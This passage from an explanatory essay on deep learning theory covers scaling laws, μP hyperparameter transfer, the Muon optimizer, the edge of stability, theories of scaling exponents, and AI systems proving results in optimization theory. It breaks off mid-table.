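These laws are fitted to experiments. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents from the data and the architecture, so a new kind of model needs a new set of experiments. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reported such experiments for models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. The square-root rule still held, but the best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's. The formula also becomes less reliable when it is used to predict much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it fits DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it. When it was fitted only to the smaller runs and used to predict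 larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute, the errors grew as the gap widened.

The Chinchilla formula did guide practice, because DeepMind had it before building the winning model. But it is a way of organising trial and error, and DeepMind had to train hundreds of models to get it. *Agentic Large Language Models* also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of users may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

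### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Hyperparameter transfer relies on much more mathematics. Engineers usually enlarge a network by increasing its width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained small image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under standard settings, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over that range. When the widest network was trained at the best rate for the narrowest, it performed very badly or failed to train.

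The paper explains the drift with a network so small that one can follow it by hand. It has one input $x$, $n$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = (v_1u_1 + v_2u_2 + \dots + v_nu_n)\,x$$

Under standard settings, each $u_i$ starts as a random number of typical size 1 and each $v_i$ as one of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the output starts at about the same size whatever the width.

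Training destroys that cancellation. The gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so after one step $v_i$ becomes $v_i + \theta u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error and the learning rate. The output now includes the term

$$\theta\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2)\,x \approx \theta n x$$

Squares are never negative, so the terms don't cancel and their sum grows in proportion to the width. With $\theta = 0.01$ and an input of 1, one step moves the output by about 2.6 at width 256 and by about 82 at width 8,192.

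Dividing the learning rate by $n$ would stop the output from exploding, but the other layer would then hardly learn. The step for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, which is already small, and its effect on the output would shrink to about $\theta/n$. In a language model, this layer holds the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or fragment. No single learning rate suits both layers of a wide network, so a better sweep over one learning rate can't fix the problem.

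The maximal update parameterization, or μP, solves it by scaling each layer differently. In the small network, $v_i$ starts at a typical size of $1/n$. μP multiplies the learning rate for $v$ by $1/n$ and the rate for $u$ by $n$. After one step, the update to $v$ changes the output by about $\theta \cdot \tfrac{1}{n} \cdot n = \theta$, and the update to $u$ changes it by about $\theta \cdot n \cdot (n \cdot \tfrac{1}{n^2}) = \theta$. Both layers contribute by an amount that doesn't depend on the width.

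The same reasoning gives rules for real networks. Most language models use an optimizer called Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When an engineer makes such a network four times as wide, the two sets of rules differ like this:

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
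| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 | unchanged | ÷ 4 |
| Output | ÷ 4 | ÷ 16 | unchanged | ÷ 4 |

μP also changes how transformers, the architecture behind most language models, compare words. A transformer multiplies two lists of $d$ numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, and engineers normally divide the total by $\sqrt{d}$. That is correct when the lists are random and unrelated, but training makes them related, so μP divides by $d$ instead.

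### The theory came first

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, derived μP before anyone used it to tune a large model. They considered every rule in which the initial weights and learning rates scale as some power of the width, and asked what happens as the width goes to infinity. Some rules make the outputs grow without limit, and others leave the network unable to change. They proved that the remaining rules fall into two groups that don't overlap. In the first, the hidden layers learn new features, meaning that they change what they respond to. In the second, the network behaves like a much simpler method that fits the data with features fixed at the start.

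Standard settings stay stable only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the network's width $n$ grows, and at that rate an infinitely wide network learns no features. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable rule of this kind under which every layer updates as much as it can. In their tests on image classifiers, the highest usable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under standard settings and stayed constant under μP, as predicted.

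The proof uses a technique that Yang calls Tensor Programs. A researcher writes the whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications, functions applied to one number at a time, and averages. A general theorem then gives the statistical distribution of every quantity in the run as the network's width grows, for practically any architecture. When researchers do the calculation by hand, it gets more complicated with each training step, and they become less sure that the intuition still holds.

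*Tensor Programs V* describes hyperparameter transfer as the first major practical benefit of this work. It appeared 16 months after the 2020 paper, whereas a lasting Atlantic cable came 11 years after Thomson's cable law. The preparation took longer, because Yang had been publishing on how signals travel through random networks since 2017.

### How well transfer works

The fairest test of transfer in *Tensor Programs V* concerns a translation model with 40 million parameters. A fixed amount of compute allowed five tuning attempts on the model itself or 64 on a proxy with 4 million parameters. The researchers repeated each search 25 times, and the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. When they copied the proxy's settings without μP, training failed.

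The next test used BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The 256 trials together took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the transferred settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a baseline that other engineers had already tuned well.

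The largest test is the GPT-3 comparison from Yang's talk. The proxy had about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target, so tuning took 7% as much compute as the main run. The target model trained with the settings tuned on the proxy reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a fresh run with OpenAI's original settings.

Yang's "asterisks" matter because either of two differences between the runs could account for part of the gain. The fresh run was supposed to share the new model's design but mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions. The new model also kept failing during training until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic, which the baseline did not use. The new model was not better at everything, either. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it beat the original model twice its size when given no examples (73.5% against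 72.5%) but scored well below it when given several (74.7% against 81.3%). The translation and BERT results are cleaner evidence that transfer works, though at a much smaller scale.

Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer reliably, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. The 2020 theory covers width, while transfer across batch size, text length and training time was found experimentally and needed a proxy model above some minimum size, such as a width of about 256.

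More fundamentally, the theory prescribed a rule that works at ordinary widths without showing why it should. For transfer to save compute, the best hyperparameters must settle at a small width while the loss keeps improving at much larger ones. If the loss settled just as early, nobody would need the large model. *Tensor Programs V* calls this difference a theoretical puzzle and leaves it open. According to Simon and colleagues, work since 2024 suggests that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best hyperparameters, but this only begins to explain the difference.

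### Depth, and use in large training runs

Engineers also make networks larger by adding layers, but the early version of μP had only partial success with this. In the 2022 experiments, the best initial weight size changed with depth, and in one common transformer variant no setting transferred reliably across depth. The 2022 paper suggested that a more principled treatment of depth might help.

Later theory supplied one. Each layer in a modern network adds its output to a running total, so the effect of adding layers depends on how much each one contributes:

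$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}F_l(x_l)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\alpha$ is a different exponent from the one in the scaling law. If the layers' outputs were unrelated, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ would keep their total steady, as it does for sums of random numbers. But training pushes the layers in related directions, so with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the learning rate must fall as the network gets deeper. Each layer's weights then move so little that the layer behaves almost linearly. With $\alpha = 1$ the total stays steady and each layer still learns fully.

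In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues worked out the $\alpha = 1$ rule for transformers and named it CompleteP. They reported that it reached the same loss with 12% to 34% less compute than earlier rules, with the larger savings in very deep models. Other theorists extended the mathematics to different training methods. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), for example, covers adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

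Published evidence from the largest training runs is thin, because most laboratories keep their recipes secret. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a technique called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale, and said that the settings transferred across width, depth, batch size and amount of training text. μP and CompleteP are designed for this kind of transfer, but the announcement contained no formula, so outsiders can't tell how much of MetaP came from the theory. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was more open about its Falcon-H1 models, also released in 2025. It tuned the constants in μP's rules on a small model and reused them across a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters. Neither organisation published a full-size run without transfer for comparison, so these cases show that engineers trust the method, but not how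 much they gain from it.

### Muon

Most parameters of a neural network sit in matrices, each of which turns one layer's list of numbers into the next. The Adam optimizer adjusts every matrix entry separately. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in late 2024, updates each hidden layer's matrix as a whole.

Any matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and mathematicians write this as

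$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain the directions and $\Sigma$ the amounts, known as singular values. Muon begins with $M$, a running average of recent gradients. A few directions usually dominate it. Muon sets every singular value to 1, which leaves $UV^{\top}$, and updates the weights $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^{\top}$$

This is called orthogonalizing the update. If the running average is 30 times as strong in one direction as in another, an ordinary gradient step moves 30 times as far in the first, while Muon moves equally far in both. Weak directions may carry information about rare patterns in the data, which could be why orthogonalizing helps.

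Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. It first shrinks the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats a short calculation five times. The calculation uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very fast, and it changes each singular value $\sigma$ to

$$3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5$$

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and after that stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan had tuned the three constants for speed, and he found that this range was close enough to 1 in practice.

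Theory also gives a reason to take such a step. Suppose an engineer wants the update $\Delta W$ that lowers the loss fastest, subject to a limit on its size. If size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the answer is an ordinary gradient step. Under the spectral norm, which measures the most that $\Delta W$ can stretch any input, the best update is $-\eta\,UV^{\top}$. This is because the spectral norm limits each direction separately. Moving less in one direction doesn't allow more in another, so the best choice is to move the full distance $\eta$ in all of them. Muon is therefore steepest descent under the spectral norm.

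The spectral norm also connects Muon to μP. An update's spectral norm limits how much it can change a layer's output, and μP is designed to keep that change steady as the network gets wider. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that engineers can recover μP's rules by controlling the spectral norm of each layer's weights and updates.

### Did theory or trial produce Muon?

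Carlson and colleagues proposed Muon's main idea, steepest descent under the spectral norm, in 2015, but few engineers used it. In September 2024 Bernstein and Newhouse showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that Shampoo, an existing optimizer, reduces to the same step without its memory of past gradients. They also recommended the type of repeated calculation that Muon uses. Muon appeared within weeks of that paper, and Jordan credits it in his account of the optimizer.

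Trial and error then turned the idea into a working optimizer, Muon. Jordan was competing in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, and Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35. He settled by experiment on averaging the gradients before orthogonalizing them and on leaving the input and output layers to Adam. Bernstein published a fuller derivation in 2025, after Muon had succeeded.

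Larger models needed further changes to Muon. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusted the step size for matrices of different shapes. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, the scores by which the network compares words tended to grow far too large, so engineers added a cap. The direction of the step and a fast way to compute it came from theory, but engineers found many of the remaining details by testing.

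### How large is Muon's gain?

Moonshot reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW, the standard version of Adam, with about 52% of the compute. Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the older method.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each of ten optimizers with equal care on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that raising the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could alone make a small model train up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer tested against that recipe would look far better than it was. Against a well-tuned AdamW, optimizers that treat matrices as a whole, such as Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. If that trend continued, they would have little advantage at the size of today's leading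 models.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the decline. They started from μP and worked out how Muon's learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. With those rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. The gain may therefore have shrunk because the settings were scaled poorly, not because of a limit of Muon itself.

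Both studies tested only models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a model hundreds of times larger, but Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison, so nobody outside the company knows how much Muon helped. For small models, a factor of 1.4 is the best-supported estimate, and a factor of 2 looks too high.

### Could engineers have found μP without the theory?

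*Quick Paper Review* suggests two other routes to μP, experiment and a toy model, and the toy model has better support. The network above with inputs $u$ and outputs $v$ is a toy model, and it yields the main rule in a few lines. Yang and Hu also introduce μP through a small linear network and a single training step.

But a toy model is still a theory. If one page of algebra was enough to find the rule, predictive theory is easier to produce than it looked, which supports the first premise. It is less clear whether anyone would have trusted that algebra alone, because the toy network has no nonlinear functions and is trained for one step, while a real run takes hundreds of thousands. The general theorem showed that the same scaling holds for realistic architectures over any fixed number of steps, as long as the network is wide enough.

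The claim about experiments has less historical support. Engineers had a strong reason to find such a rule, and some tried. According to *Tensor Programs V*, Park and colleagues measured in 2019 how the best ratio of learning rate to batch size changes with width. They found a pattern, but it did not hold in networks with normalization layers, which nearly all modern networks have. A sweep over one learning rate could not have found the rule, because the initial sizes and learning rates of several layers must change together. With three types of weights, two exponents for each and only three candidate values per exponent, there are 729 possible rules, and an engineer would have to test each at several widths. That is too many to try casually, though an automated search on small networks could test them.

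Experiments have since shown that μP is neither the only rule that works nor the best. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), used no theory of width. It fitted curves for the best learning rate and batch size at small scale and extrapolated them to its large models. On its curve, the learning rate falls by a little more than half when compute rises a thousandfold. Everett, Xiao and colleagues, in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that hyperparameters could transfer under every scheme they tried, including the standard one, if each layer had the right learning rate. Their version of the standard scheme beat μP, and the best rules were often ones that μP's assumptions had excluded. They did not rely on experiment alone, but also derived new rules from weaker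 assumptions.

Some evidence also suggests that μP works for a different reason than the theory gives. The rule assumes that each layer's updates stay aligned with its inputs, as in the sum of squares above. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that in language models this holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates steady across widths. μP mostly acts as a gentler learning-rate warm-up, and they could largely replace it by changing the warm-up schedule.

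Yang and Hu published their rule almost four years before the study by Everett and colleagues. In that time, engineers could tune large models by tuning small ones, using a method that nobody had found by experiment.

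## What can deep learning theory not yet predict?

Knowing how to rescale the learning rate for a wider network settles only one of the many decisions in building a model. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory they call learning mechanics will cover far more of them. It would start from the equations of training and predict how a network's loss, weights and representations (the numbers its hidden layers compute from an input) change during a run. It would predict typical behavior, whereas older learning theory mostly proved worst-case guarantees, which are usually too loose for engineers to use.

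They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove every nonlinear function from a deep network, they can calculate its whole course of training, and they find that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Networks often become easier to analyse as their width or depth goes to infinity, which is how Yang and Hu arrived at μP.
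- Some overall measurements follow simple formulas, such as scaling laws.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters. In plain gradient descent on random batches, for example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size hardly changes the course of training, as long as the network sees the same number of examples.
- Different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

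This is good evidence that training has regularities, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict them, since experimenters found many before theorists could explain them. The same paper lists ten open problems, which include much of what an engineer would want to know.

### The edge of stability

Theorists can largely explain one regularity about curvature. In the toy model $L = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, training with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.01 \times 190 = -0.9$, so the error shrinks toward zero. At 210, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large.

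In a real network, the curvature varies with direction, and theorists call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, computing every gradient from the whole dataset. At each learning rate they plotted, the sharpness rose to about the limit of $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above it, though one might expect a well-chosen learning rate to keep the sharpness safely below. They called this the edge of stability.

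Training doesn't blow up there because a network's loss is not an exact quadratic. Suppose the curvature $a$ in one direction, $x$, depends on the network's position $y$ in another:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(y)\,x^2$$

If $a$ is slightly above $2/\eta$, $x$ swings back and forth by growing amounts. But gradient descent also moves $y$, and this changes the curvature:

$$\Delta y = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,a'(y)\,x^2, \qquad \Delta a \approx a'(y)\,\Delta y = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,[a'(y)]^2\,x^2$$

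Squares are never negative, so the swings can only lower the curvature, and larger swings lower it faster. Once the curvature falls below the limit, the swings die down. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this self-correction in 2022. Cohen and others later showed that training behaves like a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and that the strength of the penalty depends partly on the learning rate. Their predictions closely match the path the parameters take.

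The calculation explains why the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$, but not why it rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. They also don't know how the curvature affects what a network learns, or why limiting it sometimes improves results on new data. The best-developed theory covers gradients computed from the whole dataset, but engineers train large models on small batches with optimizers such as Adam.

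The learning rate influences where the curvature ends up, so an engineer can't calculate the best learning rate by measuring the curvature at the start and putting it into the toy formula. So far, the theory mainly explains what Cohen had already measured.

### Why does loss fall at the rate it does?

Scaling laws have a similar gap. If text is the only thing in short supply, the loss after training on $D$ tokens is roughly

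$$L(D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any amount of text could reach. The exponent $\alpha_D$ determines how much more text is worth. Halving the reducible loss, the part above $L_\infty$, takes $2^{1/\alpha_D}$ times as much text. That is 8 times as much if the exponent is 1/3, and 42 times as much if it is 0.185.

Simon and colleagues regard calculating these exponents in advance as a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and they say no theory yet passes it reliably in realistic settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made the most direct attempt. They measured two properties of a text. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader sees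 more of the preceding tokens, and the part that context can remove shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of $D$ tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so the model can use tokens up to a distance $n^*$ at which the real correlation is about that size:

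$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, most of its remaining error comes from ignoring what lies beyond it. This gives

$$L(D) - L_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

More text therefore helps mainly by letting the model make use of words further back.

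For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measurements $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, $\gamma = 0.265$ and $\beta = 0.94$ give 0.141. The team then trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates, even though the team had not fitted the theory to those losses.

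This result covers a narrow case. It leaves out limits on model size and compute, which a laboratory has to trade off against the amount of training text. In the tests, $n^*$ reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept 100,000 or more. There are also far too many long sequences of words to count how often each occurs, so the team estimated $\gamma$ from trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. But a developer would still have to train a good model before using the formula.

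Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the opposite, that the exponents come from the network and hardly depend on the data. They attribute the main one to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. For a network of width $m$ with $\ell$ layers, their formula is

$$L = L_\infty + A\,D^{-1/3} + B\,m^{-1} + K\,\ell^{-1}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. Changing the architecture alters only the coefficients $A$, $B$ and $K$, and the same is true of most variation in the data. The formula fits DeepMind's Chinchilla runs well once those with too little training are excluded. Earlier estimates of the data exponent from those runs, 0.28 and then 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3.

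The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted are below 1/3 by far more than their margins of error, so 1/3 can't hold everywhere. But Liu and Gore assume that every training step uses new text, while Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models limited text and more than enough capacity and compute to learn from it. Their tests also don't settle whether the exponent depends on the data, because the predictions for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only about one and a half times their combined standard error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local, empirical models because their slopes can change from one experimental setting to another.

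A developer would spend money differently depending on which theory of what limits the loss is right. If the limit is the amount of text, the developer would look for more of it. Liu and Gore think the limit may instead be the number of training steps, in which case a developer with enough varied, high-quality text could make progress by reusing it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes theory about repeated passes over the same data as urgently needed. It also reports a lack of theory that predicts how exponents and constants change with choices such as batch size.

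Even small models are hard to analyse. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives scaling laws for a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. The derived curves closely matched experiments on real text, but the paper describes first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings".

### Which design will win, and what will it learn?

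Theorists are further from a prediction for optimizers. Simon and colleagues say it remains fundamentally unclear why Adam and Muon outperform plain gradient descent on language models, so theory offers little help in choosing their successor. The spectral norm describes the step Muon takes, but this description doesn't explain why measuring an update that way should suit a language model.

Theory also can't yet predict which architecture will perform best. Computer-vision researchers long debated whether transformers were better than convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. Experiments eventually showed that the two perform about equally well with the same compute, data and training recipe. A theory that predicted this result could have settled the debate sooner. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may have the same exponent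 and differ only in the constant in front of it. If so, the constant would determine which architecture performs better, and their theory doesn't predict the constant.

Nobody can calculate what a model will learn from a dataset, either. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* gives the example of writing code in Ruby, writing code in Python, and designing a jet turbine. The first two tasks are obviously more alike, but someone with only a loss function for each task would have no principled way to work that out. A developer who wants to know whether more Python in the training data will improve a model's Ruby has to train models to find out.

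Predicting when a skill will appear is just as hard, and the loss is a poor guide because it is an average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Skills that require many steps can also seem to appear suddenly. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on 20-step tasks from 12% to 82%.

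Theorists can predict how long a deep linear network will take to learn a pattern, and a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long. But they need to know the patterns in the data first, and nobody has a list of them for human language. Nguyen adds that theorists often can't specify in advance when a network will generalize, meaning do well on new examples. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, but none is about when a model will acquire a particular skill. They compare the study of capabilities to psychology and their own subject to physics.

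### Will the gaps last?

According to *Quick Paper Review*, the argument that some theory of deep learning will exist is stronger than the argument that it will be useful or broad. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with large language models. This evidence is anecdotal, and the Falcon-H1 team's use of μP is a counterexample. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics is not designed to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even a successful version would leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. The reviewer has since become slightly more positive about the theory of very wide networks.

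A commenter on the review instead concludes that the complexity that matters is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of networks and training still explain little about leading models. A 2016 experiment supports this. Researchers gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned them. The same networks did well on new images when the labels were correct, but no network can do better than chance on new images with random labels. A theory that leaves out the data can't explain this difference.

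The reviewer mentions this experiment but doubts that a theory of data would be any more useful. The learning procedure also matters, since a rock would learn nothing from even the best data. There may also be no adequate explanation to find.

Nguyen raises a similar possibility about trained networks, whose computations may have no description that is short or that people can understand. A machine might still be able to use a description too long for a person. But if the shortest description of a network is about as long as the network itself, predicting its behaviour in detail may take about as much work as running it. Researchers could still forecast the loss, as they already do with scaling laws, but individual skills could be much harder to forecast.

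Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently and that most major sciences took decades to develop. Imbue, where Simon works, adds that engineers have now converged on reproducible training methods, and that infinite-width calculations are more relevant when real layers are 10,000 units wide. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, and consider it part of the same project. Cagnetta and colleagues' work supports this view, since it combines two statistics of the text with an assumption about how quickly networks learn.

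Their most practical reply is that engineers can benefit from "local theories" of single parts without a theory of the whole model. Their examples are scaling laws, μP, new optimizers and data attribution, which estimates which training examples led to a given output. This is a good answer for a choice like the learning rate, where the engineer needs one number and can check it, but it is weaker when data, architecture and training interact. A developer choosing new data, for instance, needs to predict its effect on the model, but data attribution starts from a trained model and so mainly explains the effects of data already used.

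### Which predictions would a developer pay for?

A prediction that changes what a developer builds is worth roughly the trial and error it saves. By that standard, some of the missing predictions are worth less than they seem. For example, Liu and Gore calculate from DeepMind's data that a network's width should be about 64 times its number of layers. But any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%, so a more exact answer would hardly improve the network.

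A theory that predicted exponents would spare laboratories the experiments they now run to fit them, but the compute those experiments need is falling. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that the usual formulas predict loss poorly when a model is trained on very little or very much text for its size. Adding an exponent that lets model size and data interact reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The new formula made it possible to predict the results of large runs from a few small ones, with about a tenth of the compute of a uniform sweep.

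The theory would be far more useful if it showed how to obtain a larger exponent, but no current theory does. If the exponent doubled, an improvement that now takes 1,000 times as much text would take only about 32 times as much. Cagnetta and colleagues think some undiscovered combination of architecture and learning algorithm might have a larger exponent, because convolutional networks learn some artificial tasks from less data than transformers do.

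Developers would probably most value a forecast of which skills a full-size model will gain from a given mixture of data. They can extrapolate the loss from small models because every model has a loss. But if a small model can't do a task at all, developers learn little from its failures about which mixture would teach a large model to do it. Suppose a laboratory has four candidate mixtures, and a full run takes 100 units of compute. Testing all four at full size takes 400 units, 300 of which go into models it will discard. Few laboratories would do this. Most would instead choose a mixture from smaller tests and risk choosing badly. A reliable forecast could save up to 300 units or prevent a bad choice, whereas eliminating hyperparameter tuning in Yang's example would save 7.

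This forecast would also do the most to make AI progress self-reinforcing. A lower loss helps AI systems do research only if it comes with the right skills, such as designing an informative experiment or finding the error in a proof. If developers could predict how training data produces those skills, they could choose data to make the next model a better researcher.

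## Can AI systems produce theories of learning?

The second premise of the claim is that AI systems can produce predictive theory faster than people can. Producing a theory takes at least four kinds of work: choosing a question worth answering, proposing assumptions that might answer it, fitting formulas to measurements, and proving what follows from the assumptions. AI systems are already good at proof, including proofs in learning theory. The evidence that they are good at the other three is weaker, and all three are necessary before a theory can predict anything about real networks.

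### Proofs about training

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the company's model GPT-5 Pro the first draft of a recent paper on gradient descent and asked it to improve the main theorem (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*). The draft concerned convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. If the curvature never exceeds $a$, gradient descent converges at any learning rate $\eta$ below $2/a$, the same limit as in the one-parameter toy model. The new question was which learning rates guarantee that no step lowers the loss by more than the step before it. The draft proved that this holds up to $1/a$ and can fail above $1.75/a$, but left the range between them open.

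GPT-5 Pro worked for about 17 minutes and proved that the property holds up to $1.5/a$. Write $D_k$ for the drop in loss at step $k$ and $g_k$ for the gradient there. By combining three standard inequalities for convex functions, the model derived

$$D_k - D_{k+1} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{3}{2a} - \eta\right)\lVert g_{k+1} - g_k \rVert^2$$

A squared length is never negative, so the drops cannot grow as long as $\eta$ is at most $3/(2a)$.

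People had already closed the whole gap in the second draft, which Bubeck withheld from the model. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) proves that $1.75/a$ is the highest limit that works. Bubeck checked the reasoning log to make sure the model had not found the second draft online. He estimated that some experts could have reached $1.5/a$ in hours and most in a few days. He reports that OpenAI's internal models, given a few hours, derived the optimal limit without seeing the first draft.

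In 2019, researchers constructed cases where giving a model one more example makes it worse on average. In those cases, the truth lay outside the family of models the method could choose from. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) posed the open question of whether maximum likelihood, the classical method of picking the model that makes the observed data most probable, always improves with more data when the truth lies inside the family. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, report that versions of GPT-5.2 Pro proved that it does for several standard families.

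In the simplest case, the measurements come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the task is to estimate its variance. After $n$ measurements, the estimated model predicts the next one worse than the true model would, by an average of

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{1}{2}\left(\psi\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right) - \ln\frac{n}{2} + \frac{n}{n-2} - 1\right)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm for large inputs. This excess loss is infinite for one or two measurements. It is about 0.82 after three, 0.36 after four, 0.073 after ten and 0.064 after eleven. The model proved that it always falls, for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Without anyone asking, a prototype also proved for the simplest case that each new measurement helps less than the one before.

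Sellke and Yin, who work at OpenAI, say they gave the model no proof strategies. They asked whether the result extended to other cases, checked the proofs and edited the text. The one mathematical mistake they found, a reversed inequality sign, did not affect the conclusions. The unreleased prototype produced the first proof, but the public model then reproduced the core results on its first attempt, with three short follow-up questions. For the usual measure of loss, the proofs cover only particular families, so the general question remains open.

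A year after Bubeck's experiment, AI systems were contributing to harder problems. When gradient descent runs on a convex function with a constant learning rate, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can achieve $1/T^2$. Altschuler, Parrilo, Grimmer and others found that plain gradient descent can also beat $1/T$ if its schedule of learning rates includes occasional very long steps, even though these may temporarily raise the loss. Ma and Chen (2026), in *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent*, proved that no schedule fixed in advance lets plain gradient descent match momentum. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under their guidance. For any such schedule, the proof constructs a function on which the schedule does badly.

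| Method | Worst-case error after $T$ steps | Increase in steps for a 100-fold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | $T^{-1}$ | 100 times |
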